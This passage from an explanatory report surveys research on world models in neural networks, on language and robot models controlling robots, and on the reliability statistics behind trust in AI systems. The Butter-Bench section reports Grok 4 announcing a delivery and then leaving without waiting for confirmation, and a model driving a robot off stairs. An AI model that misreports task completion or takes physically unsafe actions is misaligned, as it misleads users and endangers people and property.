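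Nobody could work out the force on a planet from its orbit alone, because the planet's own mass has almost no effect on the orbit. This may also make the test seem unfair, but Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with it by giving the network two true forces from each test system. More convincingly, the network also failed on our solar system, where they had cancelled out the masses by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was always 1. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements around each other do reveal the masses. The search again returned a wrong formula, in which the force falls off exponentially with distance.

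### How training can favour Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. When training starts, the network has no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the order only roughly. In its latent representations, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. A network that can't measure distances accurately has little chance of learning how force depends on them.

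Liu and colleagues therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, and the network then predicted orbits better than versions that used tokens. But the network represented force precisely only when the researchers also limited how many past positions it could use.

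Newton's laws need only two. If rₜ is the planet's position at step t and Δt is the time between steps, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(rₜ) Δt²

The term 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ continues the planet's last movement in a straight line, and a(rₜ) is the acceleration due to gravity at its current position.

When the network could use only two positions, a probe could read the force from its latent representations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it could use 100 positions, the R² for force dropped to about 0.9, but a probe could now read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. So the network apparently fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler would have done, when it has a long history, and calculates something like a force when it has a short one.

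The network with the long history was also more accurate, because a curve through many noisy points depends less on any one of them. Training for accuracy on such orbits would therefore favour Kepler's method, whereas Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's by withholding information from the network. They suggest that a network that represents forces would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation and did not test it, as they could have by adding a second sun. Every sun in their simulations had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

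The high score for force may also show little more than that the network predicts well from two positions. By the equation above, acceleration is roughly the difference between the planet's next position and the position it would have reached in a straight line. So any network that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next already contains the force, in a form that a simple probe can read.

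Kepler's ellipses work for any planet around any single star, so they are more than a crude shortcut, but they fail for a spacecraft that fires its engine. Whether a rule counts as a law or a shortcut depends partly on how wide a range of cases it has to cover.

### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier asked a similar question about a street map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes as sequences of compass directions. Without giving any network a map, they trained one on the shortest routes, another on nearly shortest routes, and a third on random walks through the streets.

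The shortest-route network gave the true shortest route for 97% of trips it had not seen. All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time. But legal turns are weak evidence that a network has learned a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a modified game of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

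They therefore looked at longer stretches of each route. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward directions should be possible from both. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 on a measure of this, and the random-route network scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect. They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route network's directions, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked far more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the impossible streets.

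To test the network in practice, the researchers forced it to take detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced its choice with a random legal turn and let it continue. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

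The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the probability of completing 38 turns without one is 0.99³⁸, or about 68%. That is almost exactly the share of routes that stayed valid, so the shortest-route network probably failed on most routes with at least one detour.

A driver who knew the city would find another way. The shortest-route network's training data had no examples of correcting a wrong turn, while the random-route network's data included many kinds of wandering. Random routes were worse training for finding the quickest way across town but much better training for handling surprises.

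### Reading the taxi network's map and changing it

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the random-route network and found a problem much like that of someone who knows a city perfectly but thinks they are one street further north than they are. That person would give wrong directions, and a map based on those directions would make no sense.

They first built a probe by averaging the network's internal representations over many visits to each intersection. On new routes, they identified the taxi's intersection by picking the closest average, which was correct 99.7% of the time.

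But a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The wear on a car's tyres contains information about how far the car has travelled, but the car doesn't use it to work out the distance. The result also depends on what researchers look for. In Othello, a probe for black and white pieces gives different results from a probe for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. And a complicated probe may compute much of the answer itself, in which case its success is weaker evidence about the network.

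An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Beckmann and colleagues picked pairs of intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to get there. For example, the taxi might have to go east from X but north from T. They gave the network directions that led to X, and then edited its latent representation h:

h → h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

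Here u_X and u_T are the directions in latent space that represent the two intersections. The route in the network's input still led to X. If the network used the stored position to choose its turn, it should now go north.

In 200 such cases, the network chose the correct move from T 93% of the time after the edit. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used the vectors of random intersections. The random edits serve as a control, because any large change might have disrupted the network enough to alter its answer. In a further test of almost 25,000 cases, the edit raised the average probability of the correct move from 10% to 57%.

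Beckmann and colleagues found evidence that the network represented streets as well as intersections. When they inserted the vector for an intersection and then gave the network a move, the correct next intersection became the most active for 77% of streets. The network also had a compass-like representation of the destination's direction. When they removed it, the network still chose legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

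The network still makes illegal turns because its 4,516 intersections share a small part of the latent space, so their representations overlap. When the destination is still far away on a long trip, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that may be legal only at the wrong intersection. Training routes almost never included such situations, but the test behind the strange map often did. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a harsh detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This suggests that a weak position signal explains many of the failures, but the network still failed more than a quarter of the harsh detours.

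So Vafa and colleagues were wrong about the random-route network's map but right that its directions are unreliable. The distinction matters less to passengers, who could be sent down a nonexistent street either way, than to developers, who could respond by training on more long trips instead of looking for a different kind of network.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the other networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections from the shortest-route network and 17% from the one trained on nearly shortest routes, and both failed the harsh detour test almost every time. The network trained on nearly shortest routes had the same size and training target as the random-route network, but about a third as many training routes, so the routes' lack of variety may not be the only cause of its worse results. Still, it seems learning to predict can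 produce either a usable map or a collection of local rules of thumb, depending on the data.

### Othello and the pull of legal moves

Even Marcus accepts that the Othello network has a model of the board, and the network passes the same kind of test. When researchers changed the colours of pieces in its internal representations, its moves changed to match.

Vafa and colleagues also found that training data mattered when they compared two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial games. Both did well on the usual tests, which check whether the network's moves are legal and whether a probe can read the board from the network's internal activations. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on the networks, the one trained on artificial games kept playing legally almost without error, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

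In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also took networks already trained on Othello and trained them further to predict the full board. The networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Similarly, the taxi network has similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns, so when it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. One would expect this from training on the next move, because knowing which moves are legal reduces the error immediately, while knowing the exact position helps only later.

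Vafa and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that the Othello networks don't use the state of the board when they learn new tasks. A transformer already trained on Othello learned to identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same kind of network without that training. It had evidently learned something useful about the board, even if not all of it.

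### Looking for physics inside video models

Researchers have started applying the same methods to video models. V-JEPA's surprise scores were only slightly better than guessing on IntPhys 2, but the network might contain relevant information that those scores don't reflect. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained probes on clips labelled possible or impossible. For IntPhys 2, they counted a probe as correct on a set of four clips only if it rated both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random ratings would meet this standard one time in six.

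A simple probe on VideoMAE got 31% of the sets right, and a more powerful one, which could compare different moments in a clip, got 74%. On a collection of clips from older tests, where chance was 25%, the same change of probe raised V-JEPA's score from 48% to 95%. The networks therefore hold information that helps to separate possible events from impossible ones. It is less clear how much of that separation the networks had already computed, because a probe that can compare moments may learn to detect that an object has vanished, and it was trained on many labelled examples from the same tests. Punzo and colleagues rightly say that their results don't show whether the networks use the information.

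In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe to detect impossible clips from a middle layer of VideoMAE, with about 70% accuracy. The probe multiplies the latent representation by a list of weights and adds a constant, and a higher total means that the clip is more likely to be impossible. Alam then added a multiple of these same weights to the representation. With a positive multiple, the probe called every clip impossible, and with a negative multiple, it called every clip possible. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in video models can be steered.

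But these judgements came from the probe and not from VideoMAE's own output. When the edit and the probe are at the same layer, the result follows from simple algebra:

w·(h + αw/‖w‖) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖

Here ‖w‖, the length of the list of weights, is always positive, so adding enough of w raises the score whatever w represents. A probe that detected clips with a red background would respond the same way. Edits to later layers can't affect a reading taken at an earlier one, yet Alam took their lack of effect as evidence of where the network represents physics.

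An experiment like the one on the taxi network would measure VideoMAE's own output. VideoMAE learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. Researchers could therefore edit its representation of a ball behind a screen and see whether it fills in a ball or an empty floor. Until somebody does this, there is much better evidence that a taxi network uses a map than that a video model uses a representation of physical possibility.

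### From small networks to frontier models

The taxi and orbit networks each learned from a single kind of data. The leading chatbots were trained on many descriptions of Newton's law and can often write a program to apply it. A small network's failure to discover the law from orbits therefore doesn't show that a chatbot hasn't learned it, though the chatbot may still fail to use it.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with a number attached to ten of them, and asked the model to fill in the rest. The numbers were forces, but the prompt didn't say so. Anyone who guessed this would need only one of them. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the number is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, and it ends up at (−20.28, −15.66).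 The sun is at (0, 0), so the squared distances are

26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728

20.28² + 15.66² ≈ 657

and Newton's law gives the last number as

2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728 / 657 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test used models from 2025 and covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence of how newer models would do. But the result is consistent with the car-wash experiments, in which chatbots often didn't use facts they had learned.

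The taxi study also tested older chatbots on puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But like the taxi networks, it did not reliably treat equivalent situations alike. When two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further statements could be true.

Frontier models train on far more varied data than any of the small networks, which should help them if variety is the reason the random-route network learned its map. But even huge collections of text and video may contain few examples of an unusual physical situation, just as the taxi data contained millions of routes but hardly any long trips with the destination still far away. Researchers outside the companies can rarely examine the inner workings of the leading models. Vafa and colleagues couldn't give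 the three chatbots further training, because the companies don't release the models.

People also get by with rough rules in physics. Aristotle taught that heavier things fall faster in proportion to their weight, and for centuries people who believed him could still throw, catch and stack things well. A system that relies on shortcuts may likewise be very dependable within limits. Somebody who times falling objects with the straight-line rule can depend on it, provided they know that it works only between one and three metres. Users of chatbots and video generators seldom know the limits within which those systems are reliable.

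## How well do AI systems act in the physical world?

To hang a mug on a peg, you put the handle over the peg and let go. A chatbot can say that in one sentence, but to do it, a two-armed robot has to produce a new set of about 20 numbers 30 times a second to control its joints, grippers and wheels. The numbers also have to be more precise than the words in an explanation, because a handle two centimetres too far to the left misses the peg.

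Contact makes it harder for a robot to hang a mug on a peg. Once the mug touches the peg, the peg pushes back, and a small error in angle can jam the handle. The robot often can't see this because its own hand is in the way. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempting this task with a simulated robot. The handle overlapped the peg in the head camera's picture, and Astra took this as evidence that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table.

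A robot's mistakes also change what it has to do next. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone to walk to the car wash can correct itself with no damage done. In a simulated pouring task, Astra's cup tipped over early on. Astra set it upright and resumed pouring, but couldn't recover the spilled liquid, and the attempt failed.

### How a robot model turns pictures into movements

Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a multimodal model further trained to produce motor commands. The company Physical Intelligence published a widely used one, π0.5, in April 2025. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for simulated housework. The robot has wheels, a bending torso, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists.

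The model turns each camera picture into 256 vectors and processes them together with the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the next 30 commands for each of 21 controls, or 630 numbers. It makes them by removing noise from random numbers, much as a video generator makes a picture. For training, software takes the commands a that a person gave by remote control and mixes them with random noise ε:

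x = tε + (1 − t)a

Here t is the share of noise. The network receives x, t and the information from the cameras and joints, and learns to predict v = ε − a, the difference between the noise and the commands. In use, it starts with pure noise (t = 1) and takes 20 steps in the opposite direction:

new x = x − v/20

If its predictions were perfect, only a person's commands would be left at the end. The robot carries out most of these commands in a little under half a second, then takes new pictures and repeats the process. The frequent pictures let it correct small errors, but the procedure doesn't require it to predict what the mug will do.

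The original π0.5 takes its instructions as text. Larchenko and colleagues replaced the text with a learned code for each of their 100 tasks, so nobody could give their robot a new task by describing it in words.

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a different type of model, called a world action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements. This is closer to LeCun's demand that a system should predict the results of its actions. However, the paper cites experiments on a related system, Fast-WAM, in which leaving video out of training hurt performance more than skipping video prediction while the robot was working. Prediction may therefore help mainly during training.

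### Butter-Bench: language models in charge of a robot

Developers often use a language model as a planner for the robot model. The language model interprets the request and chooses the next step, such as "pick up the mug", and the robot model produces the movement. Google DeepMind and the robot maker Figure both do this, according to *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025).

To test the planner alone, Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs used a small wheeled robot without arms, which needed no robot model. A language model had to deliver butter in a real building. It received pictures and a map, and could drive, turn, go to a point on the map, take photographs and send messages. Each model tried five partial tasks and one complete delivery, five times each. Three people who did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand controlled the same robot through a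 web page with the same tools.

| Task | Best model (%) | Average of six models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 80 | 43 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20 | 10 | 67 |
| Split a long route into short stages | 60 | 20 | 100 |
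| Complete the whole delivery | 40 | 27 | 100 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, at 40% overall, while people averaged 95%. Some of the failures have little to do with physics. Grok 4, for example, announced that the butter had arrived but returned to its charger six seconds later instead of waiting for an answer. A more relevant failure involved a user who was not where the map showed. No model detected this from the camera and requested the user's new location. That resembles Marcus's complaint that these systems don't keep an updated record of the world.

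Route planning was poor too. Models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even when walls were in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% to luck, because repeated failed attempts made the robot drift around a corner.

They also conclude that training a model specially for robotics doesn't help, because Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 succeeded in only 8 of 30 attempts (27%). Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. The gap between the models and people is much too large to be chance, but all the models date from 2025.

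### Moravec's paradox in 2026

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement were refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, and that people find seeing and grasping easy only because they inherit so much of the ability.

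*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could control simulated robot arms on the 42 tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. The models chose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. GPT-6 Astra, with no special training for the tasks, had an average success rate of 22.5% over 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 robot models. But the language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the robot models did not, so GPT-6 Astra's small lead is weak evidence that it controls robots better, and the differences between tasks are more informative.

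| Task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Best robot model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60 | 4.7 |
| Solve an equation | 40 | 0 |
| Stack blocks as instructed | 40 | 2.7 |
| Build a tower | 2 | 78.7 |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0 | 59.3 |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4 | 42 |

These cases are among the most extreme, but they fit Moravec's observation. Astra could often solve an equation and move the pieces to show the answer, yet it almost never built a tower. In one attempt, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

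The paradox is a worse guide to what is possible. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts with the same controls. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo when it could first study recorded demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate, because it often noticed that something had gone wrong and tried again. But the simulation paused while Astra was thinking, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue.

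Since Astra is good at working out what to do and robot models are better at precise movements, the same researchers tried combining Astra with π0.5. On its own, π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of RoboDojo attempts. When Astra only gave π0.5 instructions for what to do next, the rate was 5.8%. When Astra checked the proposed movements and could change or reject them, the rate rose to between 24% and 26%. Better plans alone didn't help, either because planning was not the main problem or because π0.5 could not follow the plans.

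### Household tasks in the BEHAVIOR challenge

RoboDojo tasks take place at a table. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by researchers at Stanford, has a simulated robot do 100 complete household jobs, such as making popcorn or hanging pictures, in seven simulated homes. Entrants can train on 200 recordings of people doing each job by remote control. People took about six minutes per job on average, and the robot's time limit for each job is one and a half times as long as people took. The recordings don't provide a human success rate to compare with the robot's.

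In the official 2026 results, listed by He and colleagues, the winning team, The North Star, completed 48.2% of attempts on a test set that entrants couldn't see. The entry from He and colleagues came second with 41.2%. The 2025 winner had completed 12.4%, though on 50 tasks and with a more generous time limit. Easier new tasks alone don't explain the improvement, because on the original 50, He and colleagues measured 38.1% for their system, while the 2025 winner had scored 11.2% in a similar self-run test.

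The challenge also gives partial credit through its Q-score, which BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. The winner's average was 0.683, so robots often completed part of a task without finishing it.

He and colleagues also calculated what they would have scored by picking the best result for each test case from all their past runs. The score was 79.5%, nearly twice what their system could achieve in a single run. So for most of these cases, at least one version of the system had succeeded at least once, and many of the remaining failures came from not being able to repeat that success.

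### Developers' tests and outside tests

Most performance figures for robots come from their developers, who choose the tasks and know their own system best. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports that its robot model succeeded in 57.9% of trials on 12 real tabletop tasks, compared with 26.7% for another model, π0.5. Each task had 20 trials, which is a decent number, but the developers ran both systems and had more reason to make their own perform well.

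Results on BEHAVIOR give some idea of how much this matters. The same developers report that their complete system, A²-MEAS, finished 45.4% of attempts on the public test cases, while the official list has an A²-MEAS entry at 32.0% on the hidden ones. The submitted version may have been an earlier one, so optimistic testing may not explain the whole gap. He and colleagues reported 40.9% for their own system, almost exactly their official result.

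In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) tried to compare robot models in places the models' developers hadn't prepared. Evaluators at seven universities each tested models on the same type of real robot arm, without a fixed list of tasks or a standard room. They compared seven models in pairs, in more than 600 trials. Atreya and colleagues describe the comparisons as double-blind, which makes it harder for an evaluator to favour a well-known company. They found that this method ranked the models more accurately than a conventional test at a single site. But a ranking shows only which model did better, and the best one could still fail most of the time.

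*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports the broadest outside test of a 2026 system on real robots. Researchers connected Astra to eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra saw no demonstrations, but people wrote it notes about things like joint limits and, for some robots, where to grip. A person judged each result.

Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one of the robot arms, and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot. It failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts, which were spread across three robots. It was also slow. The humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for Astra to respond, and a single trial of picking up an object and dropping it took over an hour.

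Even so, 17 successes in 18 trials are hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark, made five months before Astra's release, that such systems are helpless in the physical world. He could reply that Astra also learned from images, and perhaps from robot recordings.

### Where a coffee-making robot goes wrong

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a real robot that makes filter coffee in about four minutes. In one step, the robot has to hang a filter inside the cup by resting the stiff ring around the filter's top on the cup's rim.

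The robot first has to see the ring and the opening, but its gripper may be hiding part of the rim. If it can't tell whether the ring is level, it should look again. A controller that treats an unclear view as a sign that the ring isn't level might start adjusting a filter that was already in the right place.

A robot also has to do things in a workable order, such as putting the filter in place before adding the water. Larchenko and colleagues' simulated robot sometimes failed at this, for example by reaching for books before it had positioned the box to pack them in, even though the part of the model that tracks progress had identified the right stage.

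Gripping is difficult because a filter between the fingers may still be loose. One way to check is to see whether the filter moves with the hand. Even a firm grip can be wrong if the filter is held at an angle that makes it impossible to set down properly.

Finally, the robot has to detect when something has gone wrong and identify the problem. If one edge of the ring slips below the rim, pushing down further may wedge the filter or move the cup. The robot should instead lift the ring, realign it and lower it again. Detecting only that the task is unfinished isn't enough. In a simulated jigsaw task, Astra judged that the four pieces were in place but detected that the task had not ended, so it kept adjusting them and pulled them apart.

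The coffee robot's developers measured how often it recovered from failures at two filter-handling steps. When the original model tried again after a failure, it succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a small network that used the history of the failed attempt raised those counts to 94 and 82. The arms and cameras were the same, so the original model had been limited by its lack of a way to use what had just happened, not by the hardware. The result covers only two steps, so it doesn't show how the robot would cope with other problems, such as a spilled kettle.

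Gripping and placing seem to be the most common problems. Larchenko and colleagues watched recordings of ten BEHAVIOR tasks and labelled the cause of each failure. They attributed about 32 failures to poor dexterity and about 7 to doing steps in the wrong order. If they reviewed all ten attempts at each task, dexterity accounts for about half of the failures.

### Do models recognise physical danger?

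A robot or an adviser in a laboratory also needs to recognise a danger before anything goes wrong. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests this in words, with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios in which a model has to identify hidden hazards and respond to a complicated, high-stakes situation. All 19 models made mistakes and adapted poorly to complex scenarios. Further training helped smaller models considerably, but the paper recommends that a person supervise even the best ones.

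*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's three-part robot safety test. The first part uses written scenarios based on real injury reports, with questions such as which injury is most likely. The second uses images to test whether a model stays within a particular robot's physical limits, such as a limit on force. The third uses video to test whether a model detects a developing danger. Google's own models generated the scenarios, images and videos, so the test may suit those models better than others.

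According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every leading model in the test, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the physical limits at least 30% of the time. These three models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *ARC* also reports that Google DeepMind added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

A model can pass a written test of this kind and still be dangerous in a robot. During the Butter-Bench trials, a language model steered the wheeled robot towards stairs until the researchers told it that it was on wheels. Presumably the model could have stated that wheeled robots fall down stairs, but did not apply this to the robot it was steering. Another time, a model drove its robot off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning to people.

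Developers supplement recognition with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes separate low-level safety systems, such as collision avoidance, that operate beneath the model's reasoning.

### What a robot's failure shows about understanding

Larchenko and colleagues' 2025 robot often stopped before it had finished a job. They traced much of this apparent failure to understand the goal to the recordings used to train the model. The people steering the robot had kept moving after the job was done, so the model had learned from footage in which the goal was already met. In 2026 the team cut those endings, and such failures fell by about half. The team made other changes too, so the cuts may not account for all of the improvement.

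Failures can also come from a robot's sensors or other hardware. When a single robot arm held a flower above a vase, its wrist camera couldn't see the opening, and Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, and the flower went in. On another robot, overheating in the torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. When Larchenko and colleagues had Astra estimate positions from ordinary pictures, it missed objects by centimetres. Giving it measurements from a depth camera fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that their results can't separate missing physical knowledge from poor perception or awkward controls.

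To test whether hardware explains a robot's failures, a person can operate the same robot with the same cameras and controls. In Butter-Bench, people succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts, so the robot was capable of the job. Their success doesn't show that the models lacked an understanding of everyday physics in particular, because people are also better at reading pictures and at knowing when to wait. The comparison is harder to make with real robot arms, because operators usually watch the scene with their own eyes and get information that the robot doesn't have.

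Success can also be misleading. Larchenko and colleagues' robot achieved about three quarters of the goals in a bacon-cooking task, on average, in 2025, but none in 2026. In seven of the ten new test cases, the bacon tray was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below where it had been in every training recording. A person who knew how to cook bacon would just reach lower. The robot also failed in the other three cases, so the shelf can't be the whole explanation.

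The same robot also recovered from mistakes in ways that no recording had shown it. After dropping a beetroot, it picked the beetroot up and carried on, and it sometimes switched to the other arm when something went wrong. A robot copying a fixed sequence of movements wouldn't do this, so training on 100 different jobs seems to have taught it something more general. Larchenko and colleagues say these recoveries were more frequent than in 2025, but they don't report how often the robot attempted them or how often they worked.

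## Why is a high success rate not enough for trust?

Suppose a robot clears tables in a café and gets 99 of every 100 cups safely to the kitchen. That is far better than the best robots do at simulated housework, but it isn't enough for the owner to leave the robot alone. She can't tell from the figure how often the robot gets through a whole evening without breaking anything, which cups it breaks, or how it would do if she changed the menu. She also needs to have watched it carry enough cups to know that the rate really is 99%.

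### How small errors add up over a long job

If a job has n steps and the robot gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it makes no mistake at all is

P = pⁿ

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step argument, like those in Cyc, without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it could make only one mistake in about 2,000 steps.

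Real mistakes often cluster, which changes the result. If the robot works in 100 equally busy cafés and drops every cup in one of them because the lighting is bad, but none in the other 99, it still carries 99% of cups safely. Yet 99 of the 100 owners see a perfect record.

The formula also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Let c be the share of mistakes that the robot notices in time and can undo. If it then tries the step once more, its chance of getting that step right rises from p to

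p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, this comes to about 0.9989, and the robot completes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. If it catches only half of its mistakes, it completes all 100 about 60% of the time. Catching nine in ten mistakes therefore reduces failures about as much as making one-tenth as many mistakes. A small added network improved the coffee-making robot in this way, by helping it recover from most of its failures at two steps.

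Checking doesn't help if the mistake can't be undone, as when GPT-6 Astra spilled the liquid it was pouring. A faulty check can do damage, as when Astra kept adjusting a finished jigsaw until it came apart. A second attempt will probably fail too if the cause of the first failure, such as bad lighting, is still there.

Developers can also have a second system check the first, but this helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could cover for another's faults. The combined versions were more reliable than single ones, but much less so than they would have been if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose two systems each miss 1% of problems.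 If they did so independently, both would miss the same problem one time in 10,000. But if all the misses come from a hard 2% of problems, on which each system is right only half the time, both miss

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

or 50 in 10,000. Language models that learned from much the same text probably find many of the same problems hard, so one may be a poor check on another.

The length of a job matters just as much for AI systems that work at a computer. METR, an organisation that tests such systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. If a system had a 50% horizon of ten hours and made mistakes at a steady rate, its 80% horizon would be a little over three hours. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks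 shorter than nine minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks shorter than one minute. So a ten-hour horizon doesn't make it safe to give the system ten hours of work without checking the result.

### What an average hides

Say the café robot breaks 0.1% of ordinary mugs and 30% of wine glasses. If 1% of what it carries is wine glasses, its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 0.004

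or 0.4%. Then the café starts serving wine in the evenings, and wine glasses become 10% of the load:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031

The robot now breaks 3.1% of what it carries, nearly eight times its earlier rate, although the robot itself hasn't changed. Wine glasses already made up about three quarters of its breakages before the rate rose, but the owner would have had to count them separately to know this.

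Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers in 1993 could not use tests in one setting to calculate how reliable a program would be in another.

The owner can redo the sum for a new menu because she knows that wine glasses are the problem. The sum is much harder to redo when nobody knows which cases are different. Mitchell, in The Yale Review, describes a neural network that judged very accurately from photographs whether a skin lesion was cancerous. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to a ruler. The developers had not thought to count pictures with and without rulers separately, so they could not see the problem in the overall accuracy. The network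 could have raised many false alarms in a clinic that put a ruler next to every lesion, and missed cancers in a clinic that never used one.

### How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

The owner could try to settle the matter by watching the robot for longer. Suppose it carries n cups and drops none. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect run that long is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, and treat it as an upper limit:

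(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a robot handles 300 cups without breaking one, a tester can be fairly confident that its breakage rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 cups without a breakage. If the robot breaks one, she needs about 47,000 cups in total.

Many of the tests in earlier sections were much too small to show that a system rarely fails. A robot that succeeded in all 20 trials could still fail about 14% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the 16 questions most like the car-wash one, but even if those were a random sample of such questions, its failure rate on them could be as high as 17%.

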